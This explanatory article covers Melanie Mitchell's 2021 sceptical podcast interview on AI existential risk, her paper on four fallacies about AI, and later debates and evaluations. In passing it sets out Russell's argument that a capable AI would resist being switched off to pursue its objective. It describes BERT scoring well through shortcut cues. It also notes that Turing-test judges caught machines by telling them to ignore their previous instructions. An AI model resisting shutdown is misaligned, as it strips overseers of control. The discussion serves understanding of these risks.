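# Melanie Mitchell on the Towards Data Science podcast (2021): why AI is harder than we think

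## The interview and the dispute behind it

Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico that studies complex systems. She is a well-known sceptic about existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI), which is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. On 7 April 2021, the Towards Data Science podcast released an interview with her on the subject, titled *Existential risk from AI: A skeptical perspective*. It was episode 78 and runs for just under 45 minutes.

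Mitchell came to AI through the study of how people think. Her *Curriculum Vita* lists a 1990 doctorate at the University of Michigan under Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, for Copycat, a program that modelled analogy-making. She taught at Portland State University from 2004, and in 2019 she published a popular book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Analogy is still one of her main research subjects, which may be why she so often asks whether a machine can apply what it has learned to a new situation.

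Mitchell's host, Jeremie Harris, disagrees with her about existential risk from AI and tells his audience so. In his introduction to *Existential risk from AI*, the article that carries the transcript, Harris (2021) called the arguments for existential risk sound and too little understood. On air he said he was "quite concerned" and found the conversation useful for that reason. At the time he helped run SharpestMinds, a mentoring company for data scientists. In *AGI*, a later podcast interview, Krohn introduced him as co-founder of Mercurius, an AI safety company. Harris asks questions rather than debating Mitchell, restates the case for worry when he thinks she has missed its best version, and mostly leaves her answers unchallenged.

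When the two spoke in 2021, the AI of the day was deep learning, in which engineers train neural networks of many layers on large amounts of data instead of writing out rules by hand. The new development was the large language model, a network that learns to predict text. OpenAI had released the most famous one, GPT-3, the year before. The episode notes of Towards Data Science (2022) describe it as a simple autocomplete system that could nevertheless translate, answer questions and write essays and code. They give its size as 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about ten times that of the next largest model.

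Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, would be a system that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence would be a system that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. The dispute is about what would happen if someone built such a system. Mitchell also questions whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense.

### The interview and the paper

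On 26 April 2021, nineteen days after the episode, Mitchell posted a preprint that makes much of the same case. *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* gives that date and describes the piece as an academic paper in form, with arguments pitched at lay readers. Mitchell published it two years later as *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2023), a chapter in the anthology *Mind Design III*. She also gave a version of it as a keynote at EACL, a conference on computational linguistics (Mitchell, 2021).

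Neither speaker mentions Mitchell's paper in the interview, and they never list the four fallacies she built it around.

The material shared by the podcast interview and the preprint predates both. In November 2019 *The New York Times* ran Mitchell's essay *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, in which she complained that discussions of superhuman AI were "plagued by flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence" (Mitchell, 2019). That phrase reappears in the preprint, as does her objection to imagining a machine with all the flexibility of a person and all the speed and precision of a computer. She made the same objection on the podcast. The overlap is mainly between the first half of the conversation and a few paragraphs near the end of the paper.

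In both the interview and the paper, Mitchell attacks the idea of a "pure" intelligence free of emotion and bias, compares present-day AI to a brain in a vat, and rejects Bostrom's view that intelligence and goals are independent. Only the paper covers the history of AI's booms and disappointments, the fallacies themselves, and the evidence from psychology and neuroscience that thinking depends on the body. Her comparison of training an AI to raising a child and her remarks on Bitcoin, autonomous weapons and regulation come from the interview.

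Harris seems to have interviewed Melanie Mitchell only once on the podcast. The list that Towards Data Science published for episodes 81 to 130 has no second interview with her. The guest on episode 99 is Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher formerly at Google. In the notes to episode 88, Harris only refers back to the earlier interview while introducing Oren Etzioni, another sceptic. The series ended in October 2022 with *TDS Podcast Finale* (Harris, 2022), in which Harris gave his own views without a guest.

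### The argument for existential risk

Mitchell was mainly answering Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Russell gives the fullest short statement of their argument in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He starts with how engineers usually build AI. They give a system a fixed objective, such as a score to raise, and the system searches for the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model, and he worries about what will happen when the systems are far more capable than the people who set the objectives.

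Suppose someone builds a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. Suppose also that its makers give it an objective that omits something people value. Russell expects this because he thinks nobody can write down what people want completely and correctly. The machine then searches for the plan that best achieves the objective. If that plan destroys something the objective omits, the machine gives the loss no weight when it evaluates the plan.

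Russell's best-known illustration comes from an article he wrote for *The New York Times* in October 2019. Someone tells a superintelligent climate-control system to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, but the objective doesn't mention protecting people, and the system concludes that the way to meet it is to reduce the human population to zero.

Bostrom's example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to produce paperclips. It invents ever more ingenious ways of making them and uses up all the Earth's resources in the process, even though nobody designed it to be malicious or to want power.

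Russell argues that almost any objective gives a capable machine a reason to stop people from switching it off if they notice a problem, since it can't make paperclips or lower carbon dioxide once it is off. He thinks the machine would do this without any fear of death, because staying on is a step towards whatever its goal is. He compares the hope of outwitting such a machine to the hope of beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares".

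All of this depends on what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can, in principle, be combined with almost any final goal. The term comes from geometry, where two lines at right angles are orthogonal and moving along one doesn't move you along the other. Russell traces the idea to David Hume and gives the example of a self-driving car. The car will accept any address as its destination, and making it a better driver won't make it refuse addresses that are divisible by 17.

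The thesis matters because it implies that great intelligence would not by itself give a machine good goals. If it did, a machine clever enough to re-engineer the atmosphere would also understand that nobody wanted it to get rid of people, and would act on that understanding. Russell writes that the machine may be perfectly aware that its plan causes problems for humans, but that those problems are "none of its concern".

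The thesis, though, is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to produce. To argue that the danger is real, Russell also needs his other premise, that people will get the objective wrong.

Russell argues that if a large asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to act, because nobody can tell in advance how long the defence would take to build. Harris similarly told Mitchell that even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse is presumably worth acting on.

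Early in the interview, Mitchell summarized the case for preparing now for human-level or superintelligent AI. In her summary, nobody knows how soon such a system will arrive, and it might not share human values or common sense, yet could make decisions that affect whether humanity survives. Harris called this "bang on".

He was less happy with her use of the climate example, which she thought crazy. He read Russell as warning about plans whose harm nobody would see coming, and he brought up King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his family as a result. Mitchell said that she hadn't seen that kind of subtlety in Russell, but that it was a good counter-argument. She offered Bitcoin as another example, saying that the brilliant people behind it wanted a decentralised currency and may not have foreseen what all the computing would do to the environment.

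This was a little unfair to Russell. A central point of his 2019 article is that people cannot anticipate the harms of a wrong objective, and he had used the Midas story against Mitchell two months before.

### The Munk debate

The occasion was an episode of the Munk Debates podcast titled *The Rise of Thinking Machines*. Russell's research group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, announced it on 9 February 2021 in *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). The motion was that "the quest for true AI" was "one of the great existential risks of our time". According to the debate's page, Munk Debates' *The quest for true AI is one of the great existential risks*, Russell argued for the motion and Mitchell argued against it. Rudyard Griffiths moderated.

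The Computing Community Consortium, a computing research body on whose council Mitchell then sat, published a brief account of the debate. Russell applied the Midas story to software that maximises clicks on a web page, because a system that concentrates on one objective treats the rest of the world as if it didn't matter. He wanted a new foundation for AI, and said that nobody knew how long it would take to build or how much time was left. Mitchell replied that superintelligence was not a short-term risk, because seventy years of research had shown that the work was much harder than researchers had thought. According to a listener's write-up, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, the speakers spent much of the hour discussing what "intelligence" means.

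The Munk Debate that most people have seen clips of is a different one, held before a live audience on 22 June 2023, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Griffiths interviewed the four speakers beforehand. Mitchell again took the sceptical side, this time with Yann LeCun, against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, as the post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* describes.

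### Mitchell's position in outline

By April 2021, Mitchell had been making her case for some time. Her case on the podcast rests first on how little anyone knows about intelligence. When Harris asked whether she considered superintelligence highly improbable, she preferred to call it "ill-defined". She thinks the many dimensions of intelligence are so entangled that calling a machine "much, much smarter" than any human may not mean anything definite.

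In the written summary, Harris attributes a stronger view to Mitchell, that nobody will make genuinely intelligent systems without a sound understanding of intelligence. Her claim in the conversation was weaker and easier to defend. She said scientists don't know enough to assume that a machine could have or learn a pure intelligence, separate from everything else in a mind. The stronger claim would have been awkward to defend even in 2021, when GPT-3 was doing things that nobody had specifically trained it to do and nobody could fully explain.

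She also argues that intelligence cannot be separated from social life. She told Harris that humans probably evolved big brains because of the demands of living in groups, and that children become intelligent by growing up among other people. She would "wager" that no machine could reach human intelligence without in some sense growing up in a human culture, and she thought a machine that did so would pick up its values and objectives along the way. That is why she rejects the orthogonality thesis. She offered this as a suspicion, and at one point added "Maybe I'm wrong".

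Harris also asked Mitchell whether a superintelligent system that had grown up in this way, but badly, could be an existential risk. "It's possible," she said, but she saw it as very distant. In her 2019 essay she had put generally intelligent AI many decades away, if not centuries. She gave no date on the podcast, but said what might change her mind. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, which requires convincing judges in a typed conversation that it is human. Their version lasts for hours and uses expert judges. Mitchell said she would be very surprised if a machine passed it, and more inclined to credit that machine with some general intelligence. She did not credit GPT-3 with this; she thought it worked by statistical association. (The transcript has "Kapore" for Kapor and "Boston" for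 Bostrom.)

The last quarter of an hour was about dangers already present. Mitchell named fake text, images and video, racial and gender bias, surveillance, and people's readiness to trust systems that don't deserve it. As an example of misplaced trust, she cited a recent report on autonomous weapons by a committee that included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. By her account, its members thought such weapons were almost ready to deploy. None of these dangers requires superintelligence, and machines that are "not intelligent at all" but have some autonomy seemed to her much more of a threat.

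Harris then tried a version of the existential argument that doesn't involve a rogue machine. He suggested that as AI improves, malicious people can do more and more damage with it, perhaps until the result is disastrous. When he asked whether Mitchell found that plausible, she said "Absolutely" and talked about cars and the electrical grid. She thought that treaties and international pressure would be necessary, as with nuclear weapons, and she could not imagine laws keeping pace with the technology. When Harris asked whether society would adapt in time, she said no, and that it had already failed to do so with disinformation on social media.

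## Four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts

Mitchell's paper begins with the poor record of forecasts about AI. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In 2015 *The Guardian* predicted that its readers would be permanent backseat drivers from 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million fully self-driving cars within a year. Mitchell argues that even experts keep making this mistake because they share four false assumptions about intelligence.

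### Springs and winters

The mistakes tend to follow a cycle. A new technique does something impressive, researchers predict rapid progress, and governments and companies invest heavily. When progress stalls, the funding and jobs disappear. People in the field call the good years AI springs and the bad years AI winters.

Mitchell describes two full cycles of optimism and disappointment. The first began with the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks, and with programs that reasoned with logical symbols. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only very limited kinds of problem, and in 1973 official reviews in Britain and the United States were so negative that funding fell sharply in both countries. Optimism returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied rules human specialists had written for them. These programs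 broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on common sense that nobody had thought to write down. By 1990, when Mitchell finished her doctorate, people were advising her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had worried about such a collapse in 1984, describing a scenario in which funding dries up five years later because autonomous vehicles "fail to roll". An AI winter did begin about five years after that warning.

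Deep learning took off around 2010 and no winter has followed so far, although Mitchell thought in 2021 that the cycle would probably continue. In an interview for Benjamin Riley's *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (2026), she said longtime AI researchers were "a little bemused" by all the interest.

Mitchell lists predictions that proved too early but doesn't compare them with those that proved right or too late, so her list can't show how often optimists are wrong. She also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, a date that hadn't yet arrived. Whether AI has now passed it depends on what counts as human level, and its abilities are so uneven that people can judge Legg right or wrong. But his guess looks much better than it did in 2021, when Mitchell could compare it with surveys of AI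 researchers whose median answers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2060.

### Narrow progress and general intelligence

Mitchell first attacks the assumption that any advance in AI, however specialised, is a step towards general intelligence. People had described both the chess computer Deep Blue and IBM's Watson system as a "first step", and GPT-3 as a step too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Climbing a taller tree wouldn't help the monkey, and Hubert thought that better programs wouldn't help AI researchers much either while the programs lacked common sense.

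Mitchell gives this claim only two or three paragraphs. In the EA Forum's discussion of her paper, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo said this made the claim hard to evaluate, but he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence. He pointed to few-shot learning, in which a user puts a few examples of a new task in the prompt and GPT-3 often does the task with no further training.

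The LessWrong post *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* goes further and illustrates the point with admittedly made-up numbers. If a chess program has 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 has 1%, then GPT-3 is closer in orders of magnitude to 100% than to the chess program. The arithmetic is right (a factor of 100 against a factor of 1,000), but the argument assumes what it is meant to prove, because a percentage scale of general intelligence is the continuum that Mitchell denies. A better example from the review is DeepMind's quick move from AlphaGo to MuZero, which learned several different games. Techniques for searching through possible moves in one game turned out to work on a whole class of problems.

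Mitchell's own evidence was about transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a new setting. In 2021 she told the mathematician Steven Strogatz about a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Strogatz returned to the example in July 2026, when he interviewed her for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and asked whether machines still couldn't transfer their abilities. She replied that the Atari program was a specialised model, while large language models "are trained on everything", so in some sense they don't have to transfer anything. She added that it is hard to tell whether a problem is new to a model because we don't know what is in its training data. She said she didn't "know how to talk about this notion of transfer" when a model has seen everything, especially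 in a field like mathematics.

That is candid, but it weakens her argument, because the failure to transfer was her main reason for thinking that narrow skills don't add up to general ones. If nobody can say what would count as transfer, she can't use its absence as evidence. A single language model can hold a conversation, write code and work on research mathematics. The monkey in the tree is a good comparison for Deep Blue, which only played chess, but it would be a poor one for language models, because the same kind of training has made them better at many things at once.

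Mitchell's warning against assuming that AI that can do a job's tasks can do the whole job has held up better. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years. In her June 2026 Yale Review essay, *Jagged Intelligence*, Mitchell notes that there is a serious shortage of radiologists. She accepts that AI can beat doctors on tests of reading scans, but she argues that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, since someone has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when things change. For the same reason, she doubts the forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that models might be six to twelve months from doing everything software engineers do.

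### Easy things and hard things

Mitchell thinks that tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, but people tend to assume that a task is as hard for a machine as it is for them. Computers mastered chess long before they could cross a room safely. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who attributed it to evolution. The human abilities to see and move evolved over a billion years, so people use them without noticing how difficult these tasks are. Deliberate reasoning evolved recently and takes effort, so people are impressed by it.

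Mitchell's example is Go, which DeepMind's researchers called one of "the most challenging of domains" when they wrote about AlphaGo's success. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that charades is much harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and a grasp of what other people are thinking. Mitchell also quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Ng assumed that quick tasks are simple, which is the mistake Moravec described.

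The LessWrong reviewer agreed with all this but thought that machine learning researchers had already absorbed it. Ngo replied that if chess and Go turned out to be easy, "we should be open to the possibility that maths and physics are too". In 2022 another commenter, Bill Benzon, objected that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, whereas mathematics and physics are open-ended.

Ngo was right about mathematics. By July 2026 an AI model had solved Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, a question about points in the plane, by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that hadn't really been tried. In an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell herself credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with helping people solve long-standing problems. Benzon was right that mathematics is open-ended, but that didn't prevent AI from solving problems in it.

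Mitchell doesn't think this counts against her. She told Quanta Magazine that pure mathematics is "the hard thing, and yet we know that hard things are easier for machines". Her 2021 paper had already listed solving complex mathematical problems among the things that are relatively easy for machines. She called the Erdős result creative, but it reminded her of a program Douglas Lenat wrote decades ago, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few that weren't junk. She didn't know how much the new models work this way, or how they detect when they are on the right path.

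Conversation no longer fits the other half of the paradox, that what people find easy is hard for machines. In 2021 Mitchell named conversation as one of the things people do without much thought that are hardest for machines. She also listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots as technologies that had proved harder than expected. Five years later she writes in The Yale Review that AI can converse "on seemingly any topic", and that users treat chatbots as companions, therapists and even romantic partners.

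Self-driving cars provide evidence for both sides. *Business Insider* had predicted ten million of them for 2020, which did not happen, so Mitchell was right about the forecasts. But engineers could solve the problem, at least in chosen cities and with remote staff to help cars that get stuck. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by 2025 it was also selling rides in other American cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles.

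Housework is the best example in support of Mitchell's argument. When the robotics company 1X began taking orders for a humanoid home robot in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the machine remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

Moravec's evolutionary explanation doesn't predict this pattern very well, because it implies that conversation should have stayed hard for machines. A simpler explanation may be that machines do well where there are vast numbers of examples, as with language, or where a computer can check the answer, as with mathematics. Housework has far fewer examples, and its results are harder for a computer to check. If that is right, the paradox is a useful warning against judging difficulty by human effort, but it gives no reason to think that tasks people find easy and machines still find hard will stay that way for long.

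### Wishful mnemonics

Mitchell's third fallacy also comes from McDermott. In 1976 he complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics, and then believed the names were accurate. He suggested that a researcher who had written a loop called "UNDERSTAND" should rename it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

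Mitchell found plenty of newer examples. An IBM executive said Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher said the program only "thought it would win" towards the end of a match. Researchers also name tests after the skill they hope to measure. When a program beats people on a "reading comprehension" dataset, newspapers report that computers read better than people, even if the test covers only a small part of reading.

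Her critics liked her point about this fallacy best. Ngo called it "true and important" and added the example of "planning". A game program plans by searching through huge numbers of possible moves, while a person plans with abstract ideas, and using the same word for both hides the difference. The LessWrong reviewer wanted Mitchell to distinguish newspaper readers, who may take "AlphaGo's goal" literally, from researchers, who can easily replace the phrase with a precise statement about what the program's training rewards.

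Mitchell has since made the point more forcefully. She told Riley that people were using anthropomorphic language to describe AI systems as devious and scheming, and that politicians were starting to believe them and make policy on that basis. In her Yale Review essay, she traces the problem to the field's name. John McCarthy wanted "artificial intelligence", while Simon and his colleague Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing".

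That history fits her explanation poorly, because Simon favoured the dull, careful name and still made the most famous failed forecast in the paper. Loose language may mislead the public, but it can't be the main reason Simon was wrong.

Renaming a program doesn't settle what it can do, either. A proof that passes a computer check is valid whether the program that wrote it is called a "reasoning model" or G0034. McDermott's exercise is a good way to keep people from treating a name as evidence, and it applies equally to sceptics who dismiss a program as "autocomplete".

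### Thinking without a body

The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a computer could have it without anything like a body. Mitchell traces this to the mid-twentieth-century view of the mind as an information processor, in which the body only supplies inputs and carries out commands. She sees the same assumption in estimates of the computing power needed to match a brain. In one report she cites, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would be enough, given the right software. Mitchell comments that this estimate assumes no body is needed.

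Against this she sets embodied cognition, the view that thought depends on perception, action and emotion as well as on the brain. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures that control thinking are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement. Linguists point out that people talk about abstract things in physical terms, as when they grasp an idea or fall behind with their work. Mitchell doesn't mean that some extra ingredient sits outside the brain. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, summarize a talk she gave on the same subject that March, and there the claim is that nobody can easily understand intelligence or learning without looking at the body and its surroundings. Children learn by handling things and dealing with people, and she doubted that a machine could get common sense from data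 without doing much the same. (The talk had a fifth fallacy, about "pure" intelligence, which the paper folds into this one.)

Ngo disagreed with this part most and called embodied cognition "a very slippery concept". If the term means that concepts draw on more than one sense, CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text, already qualifies. If it means that thinking involves perceiving and acting, programs that learn by trial and error in a simulated world also qualify.

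The LessWrong reviewer argued that even if the body does some of the computing, engineers would perhaps need two, ten or even a hundred times more computing power than the brain alone suggests, which wouldn't matter much in the long run. A commenter thought this conceded too much, since nearly all the computing happens in the brain, and said a better reason to want a body is that it helps a learner find out what causes what. A child can push a block, then not push it, and compare the results. The commenter considered watching thousands of hours of video a much worse way to learn this, but added that a good simulation might work as well as a robot, and that the body needn't be humanlike.

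Mitchell's present view is close to that commenter's. She told Riley in March 2026 that she was "agnostic" on whether intelligence requires a body, though having one "certainly makes learning more efficient". This is a much weaker claim than the paper's. Three months later, in The Yale Review, she sounded less agnostic, listing embodiment, along with a sense of self and caring about consequences, among the reasons training on language alone won't produce humanlike intelligence.

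Nearly all the paper's evidence is about how humans think, so it can't show that other kinds of mind must work the same way. Mathematics is a good test of whether they do. Mitchell mentioned to Strogatz a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who argue that mathematical ideas come from bodily experience through metaphor. They may be right about people, but systems without bodies now prove new theorems, perhaps by borrowing ideas that people wrote down, so a machine doesn't need its own body for that kind of work. The slow progress of home robots fits Mitchell's weaker claim that learning about the physical world is much harder for a machine that can't practise in it.

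### Mitchell's own timeline

Mitchell criticises other people's predicted dates for advanced AI without offering her own. In the EA Forum discussion, Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wished that sceptics such as Mitchell and Marcus would build models and make numerical predictions. He said he couldn't tell whether they expected advanced AI sooner or later than the people who had published numbers. Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell did talk about "century plus timelines here and there", which fits the "many decades, if not centuries" of her 2019 essay. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Shulman added that one of her tweets looked like "vague backtracking".

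She has sounded surer at other times. Fudzilla reports her as certain that the latest forecasts of imminent human-level AI would fall short, as earlier ones had. It is hard to say when such a prediction has failed, because "imminent" isn't a date. The statistician I. J. Good made a prediction around 1960 that was easier to check. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes his guess that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", if anyone built one in the next hundred years. That gives a range of about thirteen to thirty years, which turned out to be wrong.

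Mitchell could fairly answer that if nobody understands intelligence, nobody should predict when AI will reach it. In her 2026 essay she doubts that people are much closer to predicting AI accurately. But that ignorance undermines a forecast of "centuries" as much as one of "the mid-2020s". Her four fallacies explain only why people expect too much, not how a specialist could expect too little, as she did herself. She told Quanta Magazine that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far.

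Strogatz also asked Mitchell whether she would choose the same career if she were starting out today. She said she would be worried. Her son is doing a doctorate in machine learning and is nervous that AI will soon do all the research in the field, including improving itself. Mitchell said she didn't know whether she would think the same in his place.

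## Whether deep learning systems understand

Neural networks make some errors that a person wouldn't. Mitchell told Harris about driving software that mistakes a picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian, or a sideways truck for the horizon. She granted that human drivers make errors too, but society has had time to build its rules around those. She would be more impressed with AI if it failed in more human ways, because she would then have a better idea of when to trust it.

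AI researchers call this brittleness, a system's tendency to fail unpredictably when a situation differs from its training data. On the podcast, Mitchell treated it mostly as a reason for caution. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), she and David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, went further, calling unpredictable errors and poor generalisation "key indicators" that AI systems lack understanding. Someone who has the concept of a pedestrian knows that pedestrians aren't flat and don't ride on the outside of buses. A network may have learned only which patterns of pixels usually go with the label. That works just as well on most streets, so the difference shows only in unusual cases.

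A system can also get right answers by using accidental patterns in the data instead of the skill being tested. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Mitchell and Krakauer's example is BERT, a Google language model, on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one item, the argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The model has to choose the statement that fits the argument: "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony".

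BERT did nearly as well as people on this test. Then researchers noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the correct answer. If "not" appears more often in correct statements than in wrong ones, a network can beat chance over the whole test by looking for that word and ignoring the argument, even though it would get the item about felons wrong. When the researchers altered the test so that such words no longer helped to predict the answer, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of random guessing.

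This is much better evidence than the bus error, because the researchers removed a specific shortcut they suspected the system was using, and the ability disappeared. People who know what a face is still see faces in clouds, so a single strange error shows only that a system failed to apply a concept on that occasion.

Mitchell and Krakauer noticed a weakness in their own argument. They suggest that very large models may find correlations in any test that are complex enough to allow near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding. But then no score could ever be evidence that a machine understands. They ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious", and they leave the question open. It probably wouldn't if the correlations kept giving right answers however much the situation changed. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that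 a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

### GPT-3 and scale

Mitchell said in 2021 that GPT-3 had no "rich internal models of the world". She told Harris that anyone could see this by questioning it, since it would produce nonsense "that no child would ever say". But its fluency surprised her. She compared GPT-3 to phone speech recognition, which also works by statistical association and also works better than she would have guessed.

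Harris asked whether making such models bigger might lead to general intelligence. Mitchell didn't think so, even if a larger GPT-3 memorised all of human language. She thought it might sound very convincing but couldn't do the kinds of things people do or communicate as they do. She added that this "remains to be seen".

Nobody has run quite that experiment. Developers made models much larger, but they also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and gave them tools and time to work through intermediate steps. Mitchell could say that scale alone wasn't enough. But her expectation of what GPT-3's successors could do has held up much less well, as their work in mathematics and programming shows.

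Harris also asked how much reasoning a model has to show before it counts as reasoning. GPT-3 could add some three-digit numbers that it had apparently never seen together, which suggests more than memorization, but it failed with longer numbers and sometimes couldn't connect two facts given one after the other. Mitchell said the answer depends on the goal. A product that is right much of the time may be good enough, especially if a person checks its work, whereas general intelligence "has to be more robust". The distinction is sensible, but she didn't say how robust general intelligence must be, and people also make mistakes when adding long numbers.

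### The Turing test and the bet

Mitchell told Harris that she likes the Turing test more than most of her colleagues do, as long as it is hard. Alan Turing suggested five minutes of conversation. She thinks a test that short mainly measures human gullibility, and she pointed to ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist with simple templates and convinced some users that it understood them. She said the long version in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet would "move the needle" for her.

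*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) gives the rules. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one seat on a three-person committee, and those two members choose the third. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants. In each trial, every judge spends two hours exchanging text messages with the computer and two hours with each of the three people, so a trial involves 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It also has to match or beat at least two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem. A session has at least three trials.

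Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stakes go to a charity of the winner's choice. Mitchell remembered the judges as experts, but the rules leave the choice of judges to a committee. Because the committee includes Kapor's nominee, it is unlikely to choose judges who are easy to fool.

The bet is still open, and no official session seems to have taken place yet. Barnett (2020) put the question to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 forecasters there gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

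Jones and Bergen (2025), two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, ran a shorter test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), covers 1,023 of these games, played by 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, and ELIZA 23% of the time.

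The two successful models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa-3.1 to 38%. The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried either.

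Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games of 15 minutes each, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. They count GPT-5 among the three systems that reached 50%. But 15 minutes is an eighth of the time a judge in the bet spends with each contestant, and a committee trying to catch the machine would be unlikely to limit itself to small talk.

Mitchell's condition hasn't been met, though it looks much closer than it did in 2021. It may also be a worse condition than she thought. Some of the most accurate judges picked the human because the human didn't know something that "any AI should know". A model could therefore fail the two-hour test by knowing too much, which would be a poor reason to deny it general intelligence.

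### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Mitchell's recent work relies on a distinction from psychology and linguistics between performance, how well someone does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. She gave Quanta Magazine the example of a student who has memorised a textbook solution but can't solve a slightly different problem, and so has performance without competence. Another student may understand the material but freeze in the exam.

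Her group applied this to ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles cover 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and their designers meant them to be easy for people. People solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

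Two years later, in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models that work through a problem in steps before answering: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers gave the models the grids as tables of numbers, with a digit for each colour, and separately as images, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong.

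When the grids were given as numbers, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles. People solved 73%, counting only first attempts. But the researchers examined the rules behind the correct grids, using a run in which the models could also write code. About 27% of o3's rules were unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. The digits were arbitrary, so this rule fit all the examples only by chance, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

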